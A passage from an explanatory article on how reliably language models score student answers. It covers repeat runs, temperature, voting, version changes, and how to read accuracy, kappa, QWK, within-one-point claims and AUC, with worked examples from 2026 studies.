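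These comparisons favour the models because averaging reduces random error. Each model's figure compares its average score over ten runs with the average score from several people, while the human figure compares individual people's scores.

The same paper offers a workflow that a school could copy. Rubin and Grissom wrote a detailed rubric, set aside a quarter of the answers for developing the prompt, scored the rest with several models and prompts, and compared the results with human scores. They also tried to work out how much effort is enough:

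- *Runs.* They scored the development answers 50 times and checked how quickly the average settled. About ten runs were enough. This is the number needed to pin down the model's average score, which may still be wrong.
- *Hand-scored answers.* Scoring between 8% and 30% of the 141 test answers by hand, or 11 to 42 answers, gave an ICC within 5% of the value for the full set.

The recommendation on hand-scoring is too optimistic. Rubin and Grissom compared the full set with the average ICC of 50 random samples of each size, but a school will draw only one sample. If the true ICC is 0.70, a standard approximation suggests that a single sample of 11 answers could easily give an ICC between 0.23 and 0.91. The range is 0.51 to 0.83 with 42 answers and 0.60 to 0.78 with all 141. The number of answers scored by hand matters much more than the percentage. In a batch of 50,000, 8% would be 4,000 answers,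 far more than are needed to estimate the ICC.

Baumartz and colleagues report the most encouraging result for schools that can't send student work to an outside company. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one of their open-weight setups could replace a human rater without lowering agreement within the group of raters. Most setups lowered it, however, and the best one varied from criterion to criterion. The researchers chose the best setups using the same answers on which they report the results, so some probably came out best by luck, as with the ten prompts in the previous section. The human raters had also disagreed a good deal on many of the economics criteria, which made them easier to match.

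### Reasons before or after the score

A language model produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, the reasons that follow can't affect it. The sample prompt therefore puts the evidence and the reason before the score. A teacher can also quickly check a quotation from the answer, although a sensible reason doesn't prove that the model arrived at the score that way.

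The order matters less for newer models that can generate hidden reasoning before the visible reply, in an amount users can usually set. Frohn tested different amounts on 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to maths questions. Three people had labelled each conversation on two or three yes/no criteria, and the majority label served as the reference. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 with a little, and more reasoning added almost nothing. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, a little reasoning lowered kappa, and a lot returned it to about its level with no reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with a kappa of about 0.79 at every setting.

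Frohn also cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored English learners' essays less accurately than the older GPT-4o mini, partly because they gave scores that were too high. It therefore makes sense for a school to test reasoning on its own students' answers, starting with the lowest reasoning setting.

### One run or a vote over several

Running the model several times and taking the most common label should cancel out random errors, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model labels 100 answers. It always gets 86 right and 4 wrong, and on the other 10 it gives the right label 60% of the time. One run gets 92 right on average. A vote over five runs gets 92.8 right on average, and adding more runs can't raise that above 96. If the model gave the wrong label more than half the time on those 10 answers,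 voting would make the result worse.

How much voting can help depends on how much the runs differ, which *temperature* partly controls. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable piece, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Frohn compared one run at temperature 0 with one to seven runs at temperature 1, using models dating from December 2025 to March 2026 with their reasoning set to the minimum.

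| Model | Kappa among its own seven runs | Kappa with people: one run, temperature 0 | One run, temperature 1 | Vote over seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Voting over seven runs raised kappa by about 0.01 and cost seven times as much. With GPT-5.4, it cost about $22.50 per thousand labels and reached a kappa of 0.71. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a little reasoning cost $3.88 per thousand labels and reached 0.79. A school with money to spare should try a better model before paying for repeated runs of the same one.

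An ensemble, which combines different models, has more potential because the models' errors are less likely to coincide. Frohn summarises a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues that used five models from 2024 and 2025 to score short answers. Combining five runs of the same model improved QWK by less than 1%. A vote among all five models did better, but average QWK was still no higher than 0.60.

Different models may make the same errors too. Baumartz and colleagues noticed that their models' scores tended to agree with one another more than the human raters' scores did. An ensemble is also harder to maintain, because replacing any of its models can shift the scores.

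### Measuring how well the scores repeat

A student's score shouldn't depend on which day the software ran or how a teacher phrased the instructions. A school can check this by scoring the same set of a hundred or more answers repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

| Variation between | What to do | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Score the set five times with the same prompt, model version and settings | The share of answers that get the same label every time |
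| Prompt wordings | Score it with three or more wordings that a teacher would consider equivalent | How often the labels differ, and the average score under each wording |
| Models | Score it with the same prompt on each model | Average scores, and agreement with the reference labels |
| Versions of one model | Score it with the old and the new version | The average change per answer, and agreement with the reference labels |

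The first check provides a baseline for the others. If two runs of the same prompt disagree on 3% of labels and two wordings disagree on 8%, the change in wording accounts for most of the 8%. If both figures are 3%, the wording has made no detectable difference.

Changed labels add up across a mark with ten criteria, as wrong labels do. If each label has an independent 3% chance of changing between runs, about 26% of students will have at least one label change.

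In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models graded the programming notebooks of 23 students five times each. With GPT-4.1, 15 students got the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. With GPT-5, only three students got the same total every time, and one student's varied by five points. Variation that large would give a student good reason to ask for a regrade, though the class was tiny and the work was code.

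Rewording a prompt can change a model's output in ways that repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal. In July 2024, Hardy entered details of an imaginary child into a Khan Academy tool that drafts plans for special-education students. Identical text produced an identical plan, but adding a space before or after an entry produced a different one.

For essays, Sunkavalli reworded the scoring rubric in two languages and ranked the models from harshest to most lenient under each wording. The ranking hardly changed in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A school that adds points to correct for a harsh model may therefore have to recalculate how many to add after editing the prompt.

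Switching models can change scores substantially without much change in the usual agreement figures. On Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient of the 12 models Sunkavalli tested gave average scores 219 points apart. All 12 still had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't measure how harsh or lenient a marker is overall.

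New versions of the same model bring similar shifts. Sunkavalli tested five upgrades, including Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and 4.5 to 4.6, and every one changed how harshly the model scored. The largest change was 133 points out of 1,000. A school that made that upgrade between autumn and spring could have seen its average move by that much even if its students' writing hadn't changed. All the models ran on one company's servers, so some of the change may have come from the software around them, but a school would see the same effect either way.

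Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. A school can avoid unannounced changes by requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model, but only while the provider keeps that version available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. A school or exam body that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can go on running it.

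### Why a temperature of zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero often reduces variation in repeated scores, but some models don't allow it. The version of GPT-5 in *Beyond Unit Tests* required a temperature of 1, which may be why its totals varied so much more than GPT-4.1's. The GPT-5.4 models let users change the temperature only when reasoning is off.

Even at temperature zero, identical requests can produce different labels. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change how calculations are rounded. Many large models also use only some of their parts to process each piece of text, and which parts they use can vary. If the model gives "0" and "1" almost equal probability, a tiny difference can change the label.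 *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated general judging tasks five times at temperature zero, and the lowest agreement between runs for any combination of model and prompt was 95.5%. With GPT-4.1, which does accept a temperature of zero, eight of the 23 programming students still got a different total in at least one run.

A temperature of zero can also make scores less accurate. In Frohn's test, GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.56 at zero and 0.75 at one. The two larger models in the table hardly changed, and it is unclear why the smallest did so much worse at zero. A school that chose zero for consistency, without checking accuracy, would have picked the worst setting in the table.

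In the physics study, the contents of the prompt affected marking error far more than the temperature did. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured questions without a model solution, its average error was between 0.19 and 0.20 of the available marks at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The error fell to 0.11 with a correct solution in the prompt and rose to about 0.36 with a false one. Individual students' marks may still have changed with temperature while the average error stayed stable, but these results suggest that checking the model solution is a better use of time than adjusting the temperature.

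### Repeating the same mistake

A language model can be repeatable and still mark badly, like the program that measured only an essay's length. GPT-5.4's seven runs agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.94 but with people at only 0.70 to 0.71. Sunkavalli found the same with essays. One or two runs were enough to make a model's scores dependable by a common standard, but on three of the four sets of English essays, those scores were further from a human rater's than a second trained rater's were.

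On the anaemia question, for example, a model might treat "tired" as a reference to energy production. It would then give every student who mentions tiredness without explaining it a 1 that the rubric doesn't allow, and it would do so on all five runs, perhaps under every wording of the prompt as well. If a school has a person read only the answers on which the runs disagree, nobody would check these.

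## What accuracy and agreement figures show

Only a comparison with reference labels can reveal a mistake that a model makes on every run. Most studies summarize that comparison in one number, usually accuracy or kappa. Two models with similar numbers can make very different kinds of mistakes, and a school will often mind one kind much more than the other.

### The two-by-two table

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had six models score 1,200 Khan Academy conversations in which high-school students explained to a chatbot their thinking on four maths problems. Each problem had one or two criteria, giving 2,100 yes/no decisions in total. Three experts judged each one independently, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The student had met the criterion in about 25% of cases.

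GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest of the six models, matched the reference label 88.2% of the time. Working backwards from its published accuracy and kappa gives roughly these counts:

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: met | 381 | 104 | 485 |
| Model: not met | 144 | 1,471 | 1,615 |
| Total | 525 | 1,575 | 2,100 |

The 381 are true positives (TP) and the 1,471 true negatives (TN). The 104 are false positives (FP), where the model gave credit that the experts didn't. The 144 are false negatives (FN), where the model withheld credit that the experts gave. All the common measures for yes/no labels combine these four counts. The table below compares GPT-5.4-nano with Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model in the study, and with a program that always answers "not met".

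| Measure | Formula | GPT-5.4-nano | Claude Opus 4.6 | Always "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all | 88.2% | 92.9% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 73% | 93% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 79% | 81% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0 |

The program in the last column never reads an answer, so 75% is the accuracy to beat on this data. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and is high only if both are. It leaves out true negatives, so swapping which label counts as positive changes it.

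Accuracy doesn't show which kinds of error a model makes. The two models' accuracy differs by less than five percentage points, but GPT-5.4-nano misses about 144 of the 525 successes and Claude Opus 4.6 only about 38. They produce similar numbers of false positives, 104 and 111 respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore far better for a platform that wants to avoid bothering students who have already understood, but no better for one that wants to catch students who haven't.

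### Cohen's kappa, and how to rebuild a table from it

Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement that the two sets of labels would produce by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the model's labels were shuffled at random among the answers. The experts marked 25% of the answers "met", and GPT-5.4-nano marked about 23.1% "met". After shuffling, both labels would be "met" for 0.25 × 0.231 of the answers and "not met" for 0.75 × 0.769, or 63.5% agreement in total. Kappa is then (0.882 − 0.635) ÷ (1 − 0.635), or about 0.68. The program that always answers "not met" gets a kappa of 0.

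Many papers publish accuracy and kappa without the four counts. If they also give the base rate, a reader can recover the counts:

1. Chance agreement is (accuracy − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa). For GPT-5.4-nano, that is (0.882 − 0.677) ÷ 0.323 = 0.635.
2. If m is the model's share of "met" labels, then 0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.635. This gives m = 0.231, or about 485 labels.
3. The model made 0.118 × 2,100 = 248 errors. It gave 40 fewer "met" labels than the experts did, so it has 40 more false negatives than false positives. That makes 144 and 104.

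The same steps give approximate counts for all six models, which were current in spring 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa | Successes missed (of 525) | Wrongly credited (of 1,575) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.2% | 0.677 | 144 | 104 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 89.5% | 0.740 | 50 | 171 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 0.770 | 60 | 129 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.783 | 71 | 103 | 82% |
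| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92.5% | 0.810 | 37 | 120 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 0.819 | 38 | 111 | 81% |

These counts are sensitive to rounding, mainly because the published base rate of 25% could be anything from 24.5% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4-nano may have missed between 130 and 159 successes, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 21 and 56. Rounding can't explain the gap between those two models, but it could account for the whole gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

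The two least accurate models err in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-nano is too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misses few successes and gives a lot of undeserved credit. The prompt told every model not to mark a criterion as satisfied unless it was confident, yet at least four of the six said "met" more often than the experts. The study can't show what a bigger model adds by itself, because the three large models used a lot of reasoning and the three small ones used none. (The small ones also stated how confident they were, so that doubtful cases could go to a larger model.)

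The experts disagreed among themselves on 213 of the 2,100 decisions. If their errors were independent and equally common, each expert was wrong on about 3.5% of decisions, and the majority on only about 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the majority on 7.1% of decisions, and most of those disagreements would then be its own errors. Its error rate would be about twice that of a single expert. That is still a good result, but the study included only criteria on which the experts' kappa was at least 0.70, so it doesn't cover criteria that people find hard to judge.

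### What happens when the label is rare

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a school runs it on 1,000 answers. If 250 of them are positive, the model finds 225 and wrongly flags 75 of the other 750. Its precision is 225 ÷ 300, or 75%. If only 50 are positive, perhaps because the label is an uncommon misconception, the model finds 45 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Now its precision is 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and two out of three flagged students don't have the misconception. In general:

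precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

| Base rate | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Model's accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of answer equally well in every row. At a base rate of 5%, a program that always answers "no" is more accurate than the model, even though it never identifies anyone.

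A precision figure from a pilot applies only to classes with a similar base rate, meaning a similar share of students who meet the criterion. That share may rise from a quarter in the first week of a topic to more than half by the end. Sensitivity and specificity usually change less, but they can change too. If the students who still fall short at the end mostly write answers that almost meet the criterion, the model will probably make more mistakes on them than it did on first-week answers that showed no understanding.

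Rare labels also make testing more laborious, because only the positive answers provide information about sensitivity. A test on 100 answers with a base rate of 25% has 25 positives. If the model finds 22 of them, its measured sensitivity is 88%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Estimating a sensitivity of around 90% to within five points takes about 140 positives, which means scoring about 550 answers by hand at a base rate of 25%, and almost 2,800 at 5%. A school can reduce the work by deliberately adding positives to the test set, but it then has to calculate precision from the formula, using the real base rate.

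### Why kappa moves with the base rate

Kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.14 in the table even though the model's ability did not change. When almost every answer is negative, two raters who mostly say "no" will agree very often by chance. Little agreement beyond chance is then possible, and a few disagreements can remove most of it.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides real examples, though with political texts instead of student answers. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles more than two raters. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the researchers agreed more than 85% of the time but had an alpha below 0.45. When looking for commercial issues, for instance,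 they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.37. On fiscal policy, agreement was slightly lower, at 88%, but alpha was higher, at 0.73.

The low values partly reflect real disagreement between raters. The published figures imply that about 9% of the labels for commercial issues were positive, and that when one rater gave a positive label, a second rater agreed only about four times in ten. Most of the 90% agreement came from texts that obviously had nothing to do with commerce. Positives were even rarer for negative campaigning, at about 5%, but a second rater confirmed nearly nine in ten of them, and alpha was 0.87. A high kappa is harder to reach when a label is rare, but still possible. Rarity also makes kappa unstable, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that with 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically.

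Schools can't directly compare kappas from different questions. The common practice of calling any kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" ignores this problem. The fairest way to compare two models is to have both score the same answers, and a report on either model should also give the base rate, sensitivity and specificity.

Pooling several criteria, by contrast, can raise kappa. Suppose 5% of students meet one criterion and 45% meet another. A model that assigns "met" labels at random, but at the right rate for each criterion, has a kappa of 0 on each. When the two are pooled, its kappa rises to 0.21 because it assigns "met" more often on the criterion that more students meet. Khan Academy's figures pool seven criteria, so pooling may account for some of the agreement. A school should calculate kappa separately for each criterion.

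### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordered scores need a different measure, because giving a 0 to an answer that deserves a 2 is worse than giving it a 1. QWK handles this by squaring the gap between the two scores:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) ÷ (average squared gap after shuffling one set at random)

With yes/no labels, this is the same as Cohen's kappa.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, people gave thirty 0s, forty 1s and thirty 2s. Two models each give every score as often as people did, and both match the human score on 80 answers. The first model's 20 errors are all one point out, so the average squared gap between its scores and the human scores is 0.2. The second model's errors are all two points out, so its average is 0.8. Randomly shuffling either model's scores among the answers would give an expected average of 1.2. The first model's QWK is therefore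 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83, and the second's is 0.33. Ordinary kappa would be 0.70 for both.

QWK also depends heavily on the length of the scale. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (Texas Education Agency, 2024) gives results for the scoring engine, trained on human scores, that Texas uses on its state reading and writing tests. On an eighth-grade question worth one point, the engine matched the human score 93.5% of the time, with a QWK of 0.86. On the ideas in tenth-grade essays, reported on a scale from 0 to 6, it matched only 49.8% of the time, but QWK was 0.87. Students' scores are further apart on a long scale, so a one-point error is small compared with the differences between students. A high QWK is therefore good evidence that the engine puts essays in roughly the right order, but much weaker evidence that a particular student got the right score.

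### Within one point

Companies often advertise the share of their scores that fall within one point of a human score. CoGrader, which sells an AI grader to teachers, announced in November 2026 that its scores were within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. The press release, published by EdTech Chronicle as *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), doesn't name the underlying model. It reports 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which implies that about 1,100 of the 1,764 were short answers.

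CoGrader's *STAAR TEKS Grading* describes the short-answer rubrics as 1- or 2-point, and the state's report gives the same scales for its reading and writing tests. A program that gave every answer a 1 without reading it would always be within one point, whether the scale ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. It could therefore have reached 100% on this measure, slightly better than CoGrader's 99.7%.

The 96.0% for essays is more informative, since CoGrader says they are scored from 0 to 5. If the official scores were spread evenly across that scale, giving every essay a 2 would be within one point only half the time. But Texas builds the essay score from two parts, 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. If the company compared the parts separately, a fixed guess for each part would be within one point much more often.

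In spring 2024, Texas sent an essay to an expert if two raters were more than a point apart on either part, and a short answer if they differed by any amount. CoGrader's chief executive calls the one-point threshold the state's own standard for two human raters, but that spring it applied only to essays.

Exact agreement, at 80.4%, is the more useful number in the press release. The company compares it with 63% to 75% for two trained raters. That range roughly fits the state's figures for each part of the essays, but raters agreed more often on the 16 short-answer questions in the state's report, averaging 84.8%. Their agreement ranged from 68% to 84% on two-point questions and from 90% to 97% on one-point questions. The advantage over human raters may therefore shrink or disappear, depending on which questions were in the test.

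The choice of answers is a bigger concern. CoGrader took them from scoring guides and rater-training materials that Texas has published, and it also uses the published scoring guides as examples in the grader's prompts. Unless the company kept the two sets apart, the prompts may have included some of the correct scores. Even if it did keep them apart, training materials tend to contain clear examples of each score, which are easier to mark than ordinary homework.

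Exact agreement can be much lower than agreement within one point. In a 2024 study that The Hechinger Report covered, ChatGPT scored within one point of a human on 89% of one batch of essays, but it matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time.

### A 92% that came from a trained classifier

*Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 92% for sorting students' answers to medical questions into high and low performance. This is a different study from the test of 523 combinations of prompt, model and task in the previous section. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. By this measure, GPT-5.4-nano would get about 84% on the Khan Academy data, and always answering "not met" would get 43%.

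The 92% came from a support vector machine, a conventional statistical classifier. No language model in the study reached that figure by reading an answer and naming its class. Trained doctoral students had rated 668 answers on a long list of criteria, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score per answer and split the answers into classes. They then ran 11 essay-scoring systems, nine of them with eight different open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, which produced 203 numbers for each answer. They trained the classifier to predict the human class from those numbers. A school would need several hundred human-scored answers to build such a classifier, as it would for fine-tuning.

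The result got worse with more classes and much worse with fewer models:

| Scores available to the classifier | Two classes, equal numbers | Two classes, equal score ranges | Three classes, equal numbers | Three classes, equal score ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 92% | 91% | 83% | 89% |
| One model | 72–76% | 49–63% | 56–61% | 47–56% |

Part of the drop from 92% to 83% is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with two equal classes and a third of the time with three. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives a drop from roughly 0.84 to 0.75. Some single-model results are very poor. A macro F1 of 49% on two classes may be no better than always choosing the larger class, which can score almost 50%.

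Even the 92% is probably too high, because Baumartz and colleagues searched the 203 numbers for the combination with the highest macro F1, then published that same macro F1 as their result. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best combinations and varies them, with a population of 5,000 over 100 generations. They describe ten random splits into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but no separate set of answers that the search never used.

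This is the same problem as picking the best of ten prompts on one test set, but on a much larger scale. Each test split has about 134 answers. If 1,000 combinations each had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best would score about 90% on a split that size by luck. The real combinations overlap, which reduces the effect, but the search could try up to half a million of them. Testing the classifier on new answers would show how close it comes to 92% without this advantage. Until then, the study supports the modest claim that combining several models' scores predicts human ratings better than one model's scores do. Its summary describes the classifier as able to replace human raters, while its discussion section concludes that the method may reduce the need for them but not replace them.

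### The 2012 benchmarks

Testing organisations often judge these figures by a set of thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), whose guidelines concern automated scores that complement human scoring on high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them as rules of thumb:

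- The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- QWK between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below QWK between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15 in either direction.

The last of these measures whether the machine is too harsh or too lenient overall:

standardised mean difference = (machine's average score − human average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

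On a third-grade reading question in Texas, scored from 0 to 2, the engine's average score was 0.91 and the human average was 0.81. The standard deviation was about 0.75, so the averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations, just inside the limit.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, so a machine that reaches it accounts for roughly half of the variation in human scores. No evidence about students' lives or learning shows that half is the right amount, and the other two thresholds are also conventions. Texas adds a fourth threshold, which is that the machine's rate of exact agreement with human scores should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans.

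The second threshold is easier to meet on questions where human raters disagree. On a fourth-grade reading question in Texas, two human raters had a QWK of 0.68, so an engine could have passed that comparison with 0.59, though the Texas engine reached 0.74. An engine near a threshold can also pass on one sample and fail on another. On a tenth-grade question, the Texas engine's exact agreement was 7.1 points below the human figure in a sample of 1,919 answers, which fails the state's test, but 4.6 points below in a sample of about 45,000, which passes.

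A system can also pass all three of the 2012 benchmarks and do poorly on another measure. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question on which machine scores had a QWK of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but a PRMSE of 0.25, which indicates that they predicted the error-free score poorly.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would also pass, judging by the approximate counts from the Khan Academy study. Its kappa of 0.74 is above 0.70 and about 0.06 below the experts' average, and its standardised mean difference is about 0.13. But roughly one in four of its "met" labels were wrong. A platform that stopped helping students once they got that label would have stopped too early in about 170 of the 2,100 cases.

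## What AUC shows and what it leaves out

The measures in the previous section all use final labels. Many scoring systems first produce a number, such as the probability that a student needs help, and then compare it with a threshold to get a label. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, measures how well that number ranks answers. Some papers call it AUROC.

### An ROC curve from eight answers

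Suppose a model reads eight answers to the anaemia question and estimates the probability that each student needs help understanding energy production. A teacher then checks all eight. In this example, a positive is a student who needs help, whereas in the Khan Academy tables it is a student who has met the criterion.

| Answer | Model's number | Needs help? | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
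| A | 0.95 | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0.80 | No | 50% | 25% |
| D | 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 50% |
| E | 0.60 | No | 75% | 50% |
| F | 0.40 | No | 75% | 75% |
| G | 0.20 | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| H | 0.10 | No | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show the results of setting the threshold at that row's number, so that the system flags that answer and every answer above it. The false positive rate, or 1 minus specificity, is the share flagged among students who don't need help. D and E have the same number, so any threshold flags both or neither.

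The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. A good scorer's curve rises steeply at the left, while random scores produce a roughly diagonal line.

Counting pairs gives the area under the curve without any drawing. Each pair consists of one student who needs help and one who doesn't. It earns 1 if the model's number is higher for the student who needs help, ½ if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) gives this rule as a formula. Here there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A and B each have a higher number than all four students who don't need help, so they earn 4 each. D's number is higher than F's and H's, equal to E's and lower than C's, which earns 2.5. G's number is higher only than H's, which earns 1. The total is 11.5, and the AUC is 11.5 ÷ 16, or 0.72. Perfect ordering would give 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

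Counting the tie as a win would raise the AUC to 0.75, and counting it as a loss would lower it to 0.69. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes both methods and warns that they bias the result. A single tie has little effect, but a language model's scores can contain thousands of them.

### Where a language model's number comes from

There are three common ways to get a ranking number from a language model:

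- *Token probabilities.* Tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates. When it is about to write "yes" or "no", the software can read off the probability of each.
- *Stated confidence.* The prompt asks the model how sure it is of its label. If it answers "no" with 90% confidence, the probability of "yes" is 10%.
- *Repeated votes.* The software runs the model several times and uses the share of "yes" labels.

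Token probabilities aren't always available. According to Burleigh, as of spring 2026 Anthropic didn't provide them and OpenAI turned them off when GPT-5.4 used reasoning. Reasoning also makes them less useful, because it usually determines the label before the model writes it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that having the model reason before it scores often concentrates the probability on one score.

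Votes are coarse because five runs can produce only six shares, from 0 to 5 out of 5. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods with seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. In that study, 89.5% of the votes were unanimous, so those answers fell into two large ties, one at each end of the ranking. Stated confidence can be coarse too. In the Khan Academy study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different values.

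When a model outputs only a few distinct values, its ROC curve has few points with long straight lines between them, and no threshold corresponds to the points along those lines. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) explains that a threshold has to accept or reject all tied cases together. If 300 students share the top value and a teacher has time to see 100, the model's values don't show which 100 to choose.

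Yes/no labels are the extreme case. The curve has only one point between its two ends, so the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If the system in the example reported only whether each number was at least 0.60, sensitivity would be 75%, specificity 50% and the "AUC" 0.625. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) gives no AUC for its yes/no predictions, on the grounds that they don't allow a valid one.

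With scores such as 0, 1 and 2, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, avoids many ties. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a 60% chance of a 1. It gives the first answer a 30% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 0, and the second a 10% chance of a 2 and a 30% chance of a 0. The most likely score is 1 for both answers, but the averages are 1.2 and 0.8.

### Ranking answers and ranking labels

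Studies of AI scoring use AUC to measure two things. The AUC of 0.72 above measures how well the model ranks students' answers by whether the student needs help. Other studies measure how well the model's confidence ranks its own labels by whether they are right, and this second measure is the relevant one for deciding which labels a person should check.

Both AUCs can be calculated from the same eight answers. Suppose the model flags every answer with a probability above 0.50, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chose. H, with a 0.10 probability of needing help, is labeled "doesn't need help" with a confidence of 0.90. Five labels are right (A at 0.95, B at 0.90, D at 0.60, F at 0.60 and H at 0.90) and three are wrong (C at 0.80, E at 0.60 and G at 0.80). Pairing each right label with each wrong one gives 15 pairs. The right label has higher confidence in nine and ties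 in two. Each tie counts as half, so the second AUC is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67.

A model's AUC for ranking students' answers can be much higher than its AUC for separating its own right labels from its wrong ones. For example, a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity that is always 99% confident has an AUC of 0.95 for ranking answers. Its AUC for its own labels is only 0.50, because its confidence is the same whether a label is right or wrong. A school that saw the AUC of 0.95 and planned to have teachers check the labels with the lowest confidence would find that every label had the same confidence.

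Papers don't always make clear whether their AUC measures how well right student answers are separated from wrong ones, or right grading decisions from wrong ones. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) converts every signal into the model's confidence that the student is right, but describes AUROC as separating right from wrong grading decisions. Burleigh and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues clearly mean the AUC for grading decisions.

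### What AUC is good for

AUC can be used to compare how well two scorers rank answers without choosing a threshold first. It depends only on the order of the numbers, so a model whose numbers all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can be compared fairly with one that uses the whole scale. This makes AUC useful for an early comparison of models, or when a teacher will work down a ranked list of students until time runs out.

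Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUC against a paper that blamed it for bad decisions in areas such as criminal justice and education. They argue that most of the faults the critics found would remain with any single measure, and that accuracy, which the critics used for comparison, is worse when one label is rare. I find this a convincing case for reporting AUC, but AUC alone isn't enough to choose a system, and Baker and colleagues agree that it should be one measure among several.

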